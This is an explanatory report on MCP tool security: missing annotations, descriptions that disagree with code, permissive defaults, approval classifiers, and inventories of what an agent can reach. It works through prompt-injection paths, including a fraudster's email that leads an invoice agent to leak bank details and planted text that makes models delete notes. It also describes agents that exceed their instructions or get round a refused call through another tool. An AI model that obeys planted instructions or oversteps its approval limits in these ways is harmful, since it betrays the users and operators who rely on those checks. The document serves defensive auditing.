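| Study | Sample | Tools | No annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar | Random draw of locally installed servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Afsar | Hand-picked servers | About 200 | 41.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | All reachable remote servers in the official registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
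| Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a list of 7,258 that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a public collection of software packages. Afsar started each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials, and 195 ran. Of the 194 that offered tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had no annotations on any.

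This all-or-nothing pattern makes the 58.8% less precise than you would expect from 2,766 tools. The sample behaves more like 194 observations, and the largest server supplied 300 tools, about 11% of the total. A different sample could easily have moved the result by several points. The pattern does help auditors, though, because checking one tool will usually show whether a server's developer used annotations at all.

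Afsar attributes the lower figure, 41.5%, to how people choose servers. Hand-picked sets contain many reference servers, which developers write as models for others, and these tend to have annotations. This is plausible, but only 16 of the 24 hand-picked servers ran, so a few large ones could account for much of the difference.

The count from the random draw omits the tools on another 53 of the 400 servers, which could not run without credentials. Servers for mail or accounts tend to need credentials, and their tools are the ones an auditor of an invoice agent would most like to know about.

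*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) covers a different population, the remote servers listed in a 27 July snapshot of the official MCP registry. Trofimov and Novikov requested the tool list from every one of these servers, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. They recorded values that servers had set to "false" separately from missing values, so the protocol's defaults did not inflate their counts.

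Trofimov and Novikov's figure of 26% for tools with no annotation depends heavily on one publisher, which runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45% of the tools. Each of its tools has all four annotations, and without this publisher the share of tools with no annotation rises to 47.2%. One combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world) covers 39.9% of all tools in the census, but only 7.3% when this publisher is excluded. Identical labels on tens of thousands of tools look more like a template than separate assessments, though some may well be correct. Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusion about the publisher's intentions, and they caution that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anybody chose its value.

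A tool can also have a label that provides no useful information. The servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but the value means nothing for a tool already marked as read-only. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that applies, and only 3.1% are explicitly marked as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher hardly changes these two figures. A host that requests approval only for tools explicitly marked as destructive would therefore do so for roughly one tool in 32.

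Shi, Fu and colleagues found the fewest annotations, on 325 of 1,856 tools. They searched GitHub, ranked the results by stars, and kept 100 server projects after screening by hand. This complicates Afsar's explanation, because the sample should have had a high share of annotated tools if choosing well-known servers always raised it. Some popular projects may predate the annotations, and the researchers excluded servers that generate their tool definitions while running. Their data may also be older than the two summer samples, since they searched for published vulnerabilities in February. None of the researchers tested these explanations.

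The remaining differences have similar causes. Local and remote servers have different developers, and counting tools gives a server with 300 tools 300 times the weight of a server with one. The most informative comparison is probably between Afsar's 58.8% and the 47.2% that remains after excluding the dominant publisher. It suggests that about half the tools in the public registry have no annotation, though the true share could be much higher or lower.

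None of the researchers examined an operator's policy, so their figures do not measure how many capabilities in deployed agents are unclassified. A firm can write a careful rule for a tool that has no labels and overlook one that has four. The counts do show that an operator who wants to sort tools by their labels will often find that the tools have none.

### When the description and the code disagree

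An operator can still fall back on the description, which nearly every tool has. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked whether such descriptions match the code. They count a tool's name and input format as part of its description, and compare the functions and effects on the environment in the description with those in the code.

A tool is inconsistent if the claimed functions differ from the actual functions, or if the actual effects are not all among the disclosed ones. The two halves of the definition work differently. Promising a function that the code lacks is an inconsistency, but disclosing an effect that never happens is not, since nobody comes to harm from an unnecessary warning. The definition yields seven types, which the researchers illustrate with variations on a tool for searching local files by name:

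| Type | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The claimed functions are a proper subset of the actual ones | The code also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | The actual functions are a proper subset of the claimed ones | The description promises a cloud search that the code lacks |
| Misclaimed function | The claimed and actual functions have nothing in common | The code deletes the file |
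| Ambiguous function | The description does not determine one set of functions | The description is only "Process local files" |
| Excessive use of resources | An undisclosed effect costs more than a set threshold | The code first indexes the whole disk |
| Change of state | An undisclosed effect makes a lasting change | The code opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leak | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | The code uploads the search terms |

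The definition covers a case that none of the four function types describes. A tool could lack one function that its description promises and have another that the description omits, while some of its functions still match the description.

The researchers' program, DCIChecker, analyzes the server's source code without running the tools. For each tool, it extracts the description, the function that handles the call, the project's own helper functions up to three levels further down, and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with this code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, the model gets a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

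On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The second prompt alone found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure, which asks twice, found 97%, and 4% of its flags were wrong. An auditor who asks a language model whether a description looks accurate should expect it to agree too readily.

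The researchers applied the program to 2,214 servers written in Python, which had 19,200 tools in total. Of those tools, 2,170 had no description. The program flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, which is 11.2% of the tools with a description and 9.9% of all tools. Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

The true share is probably somewhat higher. A hand check of 200 tools the program had flagged and 200 it had cleared found that eight of the flags and five of the clearances were wrong. The program cleared about 15,100 tools in the full set, so the same error rate there would mean around 380 missed cases. Adding these and removing the false flags gives about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with a description. On this estimate, the program finds about 83% of the inconsistent tools in the full set, compared with 97% in the hand-checked sample, where half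 the tools were flagged. Because the estimate rests on only five errors, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

Only some of these mismatches hide a capability. The most common type, overclaimed functions, makes up 35.4% of the flagged tools, and these tools usually do less than their descriptions claim. Undisclosed side effects account for 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 2.8% of all tools with a description. Counting undeclared, misclaimed and ambiguous functions as well raises the share of all described tools to about 7%. At that rate, an agent with 12 tools drawn at random from such servers would have a better than even chance of having at least one such tool. The chance for an actual agent could be quite different, because real tools come in groups from the same server and mismatches cluster.

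Some overclaims are dangerous too, because the missing function is a safeguard. One tool that submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange is described as requiring the user to approve each order first, but its code submits orders directly. Another is described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but it runs any command it receives and makes the changes permanent. An operator who allowed either tool based on its description would have explicitly approved behavior that the tool does not have.

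In other cases, the description simply omits a capability. A tool that claims to convert a "local PDF file" to text uploads the document to an outside service. If the invoice agent used it, every supplier's invoice would leave the firm, although the operator had approved a conversion on the firm's own computer. Such a tool need not be malicious. Shi, Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may change the code and forget to update the description, which leaves the same gap in the policy.

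Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for this comparison. In the hand-checked set, the code scanner Semgrep flagged five of the 197 inconsistent tools, and Bandit flagged 34. DCIChecker flagged 192, but the test favored it because the researchers had chosen half the hand-checked set from tools it had flagged. The scanners also look for vulnerable code, and code that uploads a PDF is sound if the user has agreed to the upload.

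About 8% of servers have three or more inconsistent tools, and these servers contain 60% of the mismatches. An auditor who finds one false description should therefore read the code of every other tool on that server before moving on to the next server. This requires access to the source code, which is often unavailable for remote servers run by another company.

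## Permissive defaults: what happens when no rule applies

Suppose the message about the new bank account arrives, and the invoice agent's model requests the tool for changing a supplier's bank details. No rule mentions that tool. The request passes through the host, the policy engine and the tool server before the record changes, and any of them could stop it.

The host receives the request from the model, and some hosts show the user each call to an outside tool before forwarding it. The policy engine, which may be part of the host or a separate program, compares the request with its rules. It finds no rule about bank details, so it applies the default. If the default allows the call, the host forwards it to the accounts server, whose code can run it, refuse it or try to ask a person first.

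If the host supports elicitation, an MCP feature, a server can send a question to the host, which shows it to the user and returns the answer. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) points out that the MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but doesn't define what a server should do when the host cannot relay its question. The server also cannot detect whether the host has already asked the user. At the invoice firm, neither the host nor the server asks, because the host allows unlisted tools and the accounts server runs every call it receives.

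### Four kinds of default

When no rule matches an action, the default can allow it, ask a person or deny it, just as a rule can. The default can also pass the action to a classifier, here a second language model, which lets the action run or blocks it. An auditor needs the classifier's error rates to know how permissive this kind of default is.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) documents a permissive default unusually clearly. The open-source program it describes checks each of an agent's actions before it runs and gives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. An action marked "warn" still runs, and "review" holds it for a person or a second policy. The program compares the action with 170 rules and 42 patterns of risky text, and if nothing matches, the verdict is "allow". Yang describes this default as intentional, and five of the program's tests confirm it with harmless commands such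 as listing a folder. An operator can change the default to "review" with one setting.

That default is sensible for listing a folder, but the rules and patterns mostly concern shells, files, networks, cloud accounts and passwords. A call that changes a supplier's bank details would probably match none of them and run. AgentTrust can also consult a language model about ambiguous actions, but only after a verdict of "review" or "warn". An action that matches no rule or pattern counts as clean and never reaches that model. The only sign that nothing matched is a confidence score of 0.60, which is lower than for any verdict based on a match.

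### When a check cannot take place

A default applies when every component works and the rules do not cover the action. Failing open or closed applies when a required check could not run, for example because the policy engine crashed. The two settings are independent, so an auditor has to check both. AgentTrust has a permissive default but fails closed, returning "review" after an internal error or when it cannot reach its language model. Yao and colleagues describe a server with the opposite combination. Its tool for deleting a whole database asks the user first, but if the host does not support elicitation, it deletes the database without asking.

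An "ask" default also depends on someone being there to answer. If the invoice agent runs overnight, the host has to handle calls that need approval but that no clerk will see until morning. In tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI refused such calls. Another coding agent, Crush, asks when a user is present but approves automatically when it runs unattended. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code starts unattended runs in a mode that denies any call needing approval unless the operator has arranged another way to approve it.

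When a control fails closed, an outage in the policy service also stops every agent that depends on it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work for a company that sells such controls, acknowledge this about their own policy service in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. They accept it because a control that fails open works only when nothing is wrong. Failing closed is right for the invoice agent, where an outage delays some payments. It is harder to accept for an agent that restarts failed servers, because the policy engine may be running on the server it needs to restart.

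### Who asks before a destructive call

Yao and colleagues read the source code of both servers and hosts to find out how often a person gets to decide. For the servers, they started with the 17,554 public Python, TypeScript or JavaScript repositories on GitHub from the official MCP registry, then took the 200 with the most stars and another 800 at random. A program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. A tool counts as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

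The researchers excluded 100 flagged tools that they had used to develop the program and sampled 366 of the rest. Two language models from different companies labeled each tool independently, and a third model settled their disagreements. The first two models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on how it obtained confirmation in 95%. The final labels identified 269 tools as destructive.

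Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about confirmation on 58 tools, and about destructiveness on 51 of the 56 they felt sure of. In the other five, the models had labelled an action destructive, but the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for such cases would remove about 12% of the tools labelled destructive. The models were also right about confirmation for all 54 test tools and servers where the researchers already knew the answer.

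| What the tool does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it has no "destructive" label | 70% |
| Nothing, but it has a "destructive" label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model itself can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but runs anyway if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

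An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between labelled and unlabelled tools is much less certain, and the 70% figure could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

The 90% estimate depends heavily on tools the program failed to flag. In 40 repositories whose tools the two models listed in full, the program flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools, and Yao and colleagues added the other 265 to their estimate. Among flagged tools alone, and with a simpler weighting, the share without confirmation is nearer 75%. The missed tools come from 17 repositories, but leaving out any one of these changes the 90% by only a few points.

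Servers that ask the user for confirmation often let the action go ahead without an answer. The researchers found 168 tools that use elicitation before a destructive action by default. When the host cannot relay the question, 38 refuse, 30 proceed anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead. Some server authors allow this because they expect the host to ask. For instance, the developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default because, they said, hosts already control destructive calls.

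Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are SDKs (libraries for building agents). By default, 32 of the 41 have no approval step. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n. Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask before ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. Twelve of the SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert one, but a firm that built its invoice agent with one of them would have a permissive default unless a developer switched approval on.

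An AI coding agent did the tracing, and a second agent from another vendor repeated it for 20 hosts and got the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts against a harmless server that stores notes. The outcomes matched what they had read in the code, except for one host's support for elicitation.

They used the same server to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. A user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one, and the list contained an instruction to delete a second. They ran each of five low-cost models 240 times across four SDKs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the second note, but the other four models did in 479 of their 960 runs. On a server with only a "destructive" label, all 180 attempts succeeded. Another version required the model to set `confirm=true`. Even when the planted text did not mention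 this setting, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. Stronger models might attempt the deletion less often, but once a model does attempt it, a confirmation that the model can give itself adds little protection.

Finally, Yao and colleagues paired every destructive tool in the sample with every application and asked whether anything would require a person's approval. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing would. The application asks in 31.9%, and the server in only about 3%. They then calculated what several changes would do:

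| Change | Destructive tools: runs unapproved | Destructive tools: server refuses | Harmless tools: user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person has answered it | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

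The figures are shares of tool-application pairs, and "harmless" means tools that the program flagged but the coders judged not destructive. Relaying questions helps little because few servers send any. Making servers strict would stop most of the work, including some calls a user had already approved in the host, because the server has no access to that approval. Changing the application's default helps far more. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools whose own labels mark them as read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools the program missed raises this share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

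These percentages describe software as shipped, but operators can switch approval on and users can switch it off with "always allow". They also count every pair equally, so they are not shares of users or calls. The choice of applications affects them too. The 60.7% fell to 47.5% when the researchers added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, coded from their documentation. That is almost exactly the result if none of the seven ever let a destructive call run unapproved. A study by Majeed and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues cite, gives the general picture some independent support. It found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub.

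### The case for refusing by default

Yao and colleagues appeal to the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in a paper on protecting information in computers. The principle is to base access on permission instead of exclusion. The argument for it has four premises:

1. In a large system, the people who write the rules will overlook some objects or consider them poorly.
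2. The default determines what happens to whatever they overlook.
3. If the default is to refuse, an oversight blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon notices.
4. If the default is to allow, an oversight leaves something open that should be closed, and normal use may never reveal it.

A careful designer therefore starts the agent with no access and asks for a reason before granting each permission. The invoice firm illustrates most of this, since normal use did not reveal its four missing rules until the money was gone.

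The assumption that somebody will soon notice a wrongful refusal is less safe for agents than for people. A clerk who cannot open a file complains, but an agent may finish the task with another tool or through the shell, so that nobody discovers the missing rule. It may also repeat the refused request many times. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep one record for each type of refused action, however often the agent attempts it, and show the list to an operator, who can then write the missing rule. The assumption then holds for agents too, provided that somebody reads the list.

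NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already applies the principle to networks. Its control SC-7(5), "Deny By Default — Allow By Exception", requires a system to block all network traffic except connections that are essential and approved, according to the copy on myctrl.tools. The control does not mention tools, so it supports restrictive defaults for tool calls only by analogy.

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) compare agent security to network security. They argue that an agent's reach should be "off by default", and that each task should grant revocable permissions that state the destination, the type of data and the purpose. They present this as a proposal, without measured results. They concede that fixed rules cannot settle everything, because a rule can block an unapproved destination but cannot determine whether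 the agent is sending too much to an approved one.

### The cost of asking

The main objection to a restrictive default is that it would prompt users about too many harmless tools (see the last column of the table above). If every application asked for approval unless a tool's labels marked it as safe, users would face prompts for 82.6% of the harmless tools, up from 32.5%, because so many of them lack those labels. This would worsen approval fatigue, the habit of approving by reflex, so a restrictive default could require many clicks while providing little protection.

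According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts carefully, since most prompts concern harmless commands that careful readers would also approve. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and in each session replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

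The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on their own code might do better. Anthropic also has a product to promote as the alternative to these prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because it compares people in the same artificial setting. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that users turn a restrictive default into a permissive one when they tire of it. 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

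Even so, a tired reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous commands is better than a permissive default, which blocks none. The burden of prompting also depends on the agent. Yao and colleagues calculated the 82.6% before any operator had written a rule, and one rule ends the prompts for a tool. The invoice agent has four unlisted tools, so its operators could end the prompts with four rules. Rules help less with a coding agent that writes new shell commands all day, because a rule broad enough to stop the prompts would allow almost anything.

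### Letting a classifier decide

Makers of coding agents have responded by letting a classifier handle routine cases, a feature called auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and by late November it was the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order in which auto mode checks an action. The user's own rules apply first. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without further checks. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot sway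 its decision. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those flags.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the server that performs the check returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, so the system fails closed in that case.

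Anthropic has published several error rates, and they depend strongly on the test:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

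The 17% and 5.7% come from an earlier version of the classifier, which also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless calls. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% is still the most relevant figure for an operator whose agent is helpful but goes too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the change's history.

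The miss rate can be far higher when the limits of a task are unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which auto mode, given deliberately ambiguous tasks, missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

Two of Anthropic's more favourable results need careful interpretation. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test of 720 prompt-injection attempts, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the same models let through only 0.09% on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch.

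Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a call that matches the user's list of allowed commands and tools runs immediately. Cursor tries to run any other call in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. If the call cannot run there, a classifier decides whether to allow it. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They give no miss rate, so the 4% could reflect either good judgement or excessive leniency.

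Auto-review is the default for new users, and existing users can turn it on by accident. One user complained on Cursor's forum that the setting, in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, kept changing back. A reply explained that the command approval window includes a box for enabling Auto-review, which is already ticked. Anyone who approves a command without unticking the box also makes Auto-review their default. An auditor who finds Auto-review on therefore cannot assume that somebody chose it.

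In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) objects to relying on a language model to judge an agent's actions, because it may judge the same action differently on different occasions. He would prefer a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. He also notes that auto mode let agents install the software packages a project lists, so it would not have stopped an attack that same day through LiteLLM, a widely used package.

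His objection is strong where a fixed rule is available. For example, a rule can stop an invoice agent from changing bank details without a classifier. But a coding agent runs such varied commands that the realistic alternatives to a classifier are often a permissive default or a tired human reviewer, and a classifier is probably better than either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

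### What a restrictive default misses

Suppose the invoice firm switches its default to "ask". All four unlisted tools now need approval. When the fraudulent message arrives, the clerk sees a request to change a supplier's account number and can telephone the supplier. Before switching, the firm should check which daily tasks depend on those tools.

The new default does not block the three effects that the agent can produce through allowed tools. The agent can still add a payee through the shell, send data to any internet address, and read a file in a way that makes it public. Each of these calls matches an "allow" rule, so the policy engine never reaches the default, and changing it to "deny" would not block them.

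A classifier catches some of these effects if the software sends it the call to review. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any command, so the classifier would review the shell command that adds a payee even if the shell had blanket permission. An "allow" rule for the file-reading tool is narrower and would still apply first, so the call that makes the file public would run without review. In Cursor, any call on the allowed list skips the classifier. The NIST control for network traffic would help with one of the three effects, since a firewall that blocks unapproved connections would stop the shell from sending data to an unknown address, whatever the tool policy allows.

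A restrictive default also doesn't limit how much data the check itself reveals. To decide whether the invoice agent may send a message, a policy engine might receive the recipient, the text and the attached invoice. If another company runs the engine, that company has the invoice even when the answer is "deny". Oswal and Cadeddu point out that making one more field visible to the policy blocks nothing, so no error reveals the change. Their companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), proposes deciding field by field what data the check may receive. This is easy to get wrong, and the paper describes how a first attempt to remove an identifier left it in place.

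The same problem affects the list of refused actions that operators use to find missing rules. An action nobody has considered may have confidential inputs that nobody has identified. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore store only the names of the inputs, such as "account number", and their table has no column for values.

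## Listing what an agent can reach from its configuration, code and credentials

The invoice agent can add a payee, send data to any internet address and make a file public, although none of these actions appears in its tool list or policy. The auditor found them by reading a token's permissions, the firewall settings and one tool's input format. An auditor can compile most of an inventory this way, without giving the agent a task. Reading these sources sends no email and changes no records, so the method is safe on a live system.

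### Building the inventory

The auditor starts with the account the agent runs under. The operating system can show which account owns the host's running process and which files and programs that account may use. The running process is a better source than the configuration file, because someone may have started the host by hand under a different account. If the agent uses a clerk's login, everything the clerk can do with that login belongs in the inventory.

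The next step is to request the current tool list from every connected tool server. An MCP server can return its list without running any tool. Afsar's sampling program requested lists without credentials, but an auditor should query the servers the agent uses, with the agent's credentials, because a server can offer different tools to different accounts. A public registry can't replace these queries. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 MCP servers on the internet, a deployed server can differ from its registry entry because of its version, its operator's settings or extra software wrapped around it. Starting a new copy of a server is riskier than querying a running one because it executes the server's code.

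The auditor then compares the tool lists with the policy to find tools that no rule covers, such as the invoice agent's four, and rules for tools the agent doesn't have. A rule that still allows a removed tool may also allow a new tool with the same name.

The auditor lists every password, key and token the agent can read, including those in configuration files, saved notes and the settings that programs receive when they start. The service that issued a credential can usually show what it permits. For the invoice agent, the accounts provider's administration page shows that the token can be used to add payees. Trying to add a payee would also test this, but it could add a real one to the account.

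Even the issuer's account of what a credential can reach is accurate only if the issuer enforces its own limits. *MCPHunt* (2026), a framework for testing how agents move data between servers, cites a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service, that exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations. Those organisations could not have found the flaw by reading their own configuration.

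After the credentials, the auditor examines the code, which may do things that a tool's description omits. The auditor can search for undeclared actions and trace where the model's inputs to a tool end up. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes a text-editing tool that takes a file path, checks only that it is absolute (starts from the top of the file system), and inserts it into a shell command. Whoever controls the path can therefore run any command, so an agent with this tool has shell access even if its operator never installed a shell tool. The researchers' automatic tracing found candidate flows of this kind in 424 servers, but their review confirmed only 118 flows, in 87 of those servers, so most candidates need further review.

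Many agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task, often with scripts. The auditor has to read the instructions as well as any scripts, because an instruction to upload a report can have the same effect as code that uploads it.

Finally, the auditor examines the agent's surroundings:

- Files: which folders can the account write to, and does another program act on what it finds there, as a nightly payment program would?
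- Network: which outside addresses do the firewall's rules let the agent's machine contact?
- Background processes: can the agent start or schedule a program that continues after its session ends?
- Browser sessions: can it open a profile in which somebody is still logged in?

Each entry in the inventory then records an effect, the route to it, the evidence and the policy status. The evidence should have a date. A few rows for the invoice agent might look like this:

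| Effect | Route | Evidence | Policy status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Accounts server's tool | Server's tool list | No rule; the default allows it |
| Add a payee | Shell, with the accounts server's token | Provider's list of the token's permissions; access rights on the token's file | No decision; the shell's "allow" rule matches |
| Send data to any internet address | Shell | Firewall settings | No decision; the shell's "allow" rule matches |
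| Make a file public | Optional argument of the file-reading tool | Tool's input format and code | No decision; the tool's "allow" rule matches |
| Delete a shared file | Files server's tool, perhaps also the shell | Policy file; the shell account's rights on the storage still unchecked | Tool denied; shell route unknown |

The last row is unfinished because an auditor who cannot check a route should record it as unknown instead of leaving it out. This can happen, for example, when another company runs the server and keeps its code private.

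### Capabilities that exist only in combination

A list of single effects misses what the agent can do by using several in sequence. *Runaway Reaction* (2026), a paper on combining skills, describes this problem formally. It treats a skill as a set of capabilities, and the skill's capability space as the ordered sequences those capabilities can form. The combined space of two skills contains both individual spaces plus the sequences that mix capabilities from both. If the combination is safe, each skill must be safe alone, but two skills that are safe alone can still be unsafe together. In that case, every unsafe sequence mixes capabilities from both skills, so vetting one skill at a time does not examine it.

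The number of sequences that combine capabilities from different skills grows quickly. Suppose two skills have three capabilities each, all different, and each capability appears at most once in a sequence. Each skill alone allows 15 sequences. Together they allow 1,956, of which 1,926 need both skills. Nearly all will be harmless or pointless, but an auditor cannot check them one by one.

Agents carry out harmful combinations of skills in tests. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), one skill found a target and another could act on it. When both were installed, attacks succeeded in an average of 33.6% of cases in one condition and 35.9% in another. Success rates varied widely by model, with DeepSeek-V4 above 90% in both conditions and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lower.

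The auditor can search for combinations systematically by drawing the inventory as a graph. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for testing personal agents by attacking them, lists each tool's effects and its preconditions, which are what the tool needs before it can run, such as an input or an access right. An arrow leads from one tool to another if an effect of the first can meet a precondition of the second. The method uses a language model to check each pair, then searches along the arrows to find longer sequences. The invoice agent's 15 entries make 210 ordered pairs, few enough for a person to check.

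The search also needs starting points and end points. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) uses three labels that work well for this: tools that take in outside text, tools that read private data, and tools that send text out. An agent with all three has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", because an outsider can plant an instruction, have the agent collect private data, and receive the result. One tool can have several labels. For example, a tool that reads messages takes in outside text and may also return private data.

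Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced this kind of search as "toxic flow analysis" and added a preview of it to its scanner, MCP-scan. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) called the technique promising but in its early stages.

On the invoice agent, the shortest path from private data to the outside has two steps: look up a supplier, then send the result to an outside address through the shell. The policy allows both without approval. Suppose the firm blocks that path with a firewall that stops the shell from contacting unknown addresses. A longer path remains:

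1. The agent reads an email in which a fraudster, posing as a supplier's accountant, asks for a copy of all supplier records "for reconciliation". The policy allows reading messages.
2. It looks up the suppliers, which the policy also allows. This produces text containing their bank details.
3. It saves that text as a file. No rule mentions this tool, so the default allows the call.
4. It reads the file with the optional argument that returns a public web address. The rule for reading files allows this.
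5. It puts the address in a reply to the fraudster. Sending a message requires approval.

The clerk sees a short, polite reply with a link and may well approve it. The bank details aren't in the message itself, so the clerk would have to open the link to learn what the agent is sending. This approval is the last step on the path and the only one where a person decides.

A path can lie within a single server. *MCPHunt* cites an attack on GitHub's official MCP server in which planted instructions let outsiders obtain the contents of private code repositories. The graph should therefore have a point for each effect, because a graph of servers would show GitHub's server as a single point with no arrows.

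An audit for leaks may not need to trace which tool's output feeds which tool's input. A model can copy anything it has read into any later input that accepts free text, so nearly every tool that reads connects to nearly every tool that sends. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) instead defines ten forbidden sets of capabilities, such as the combination of accessing credentials, reading files and sending data over the network, and checks whether a group of skills contains every capability in a set.

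This test is quick, but it flags almost any useful collection. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, reports 449 scanner findings against groups of its skills. One finding lists nearly every skill that reads data as a possible link in a chain. Drawing the arrows is worth the effort when a step needs something specific, such as the file name in step 4 of the invoice path, because they then show which single step the firm would have to block.

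### SkillScope: comparing a skill's actions with the task

An inventory shows what an agent can do, but not whether a given task requires it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines public skills for actions that the user's task doesn't require. One skill, "deep-work", records the user's working sessions and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect the machine's network settings and command history for sending.

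Wu and colleagues define an action as over-privileged for a given request if it is of a sensitive type and is either outside the authority that the request conveys or unnecessary for the request. Sensitive types include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the skill can still carry out the required steps and achieve the user's goal without it. The same action can therefore be proper for one request and over-privileged for another. For example, sending a report to a server is over-privileged if the user wanted a summary on the screen, but not if the user asked for the report to be sent there.

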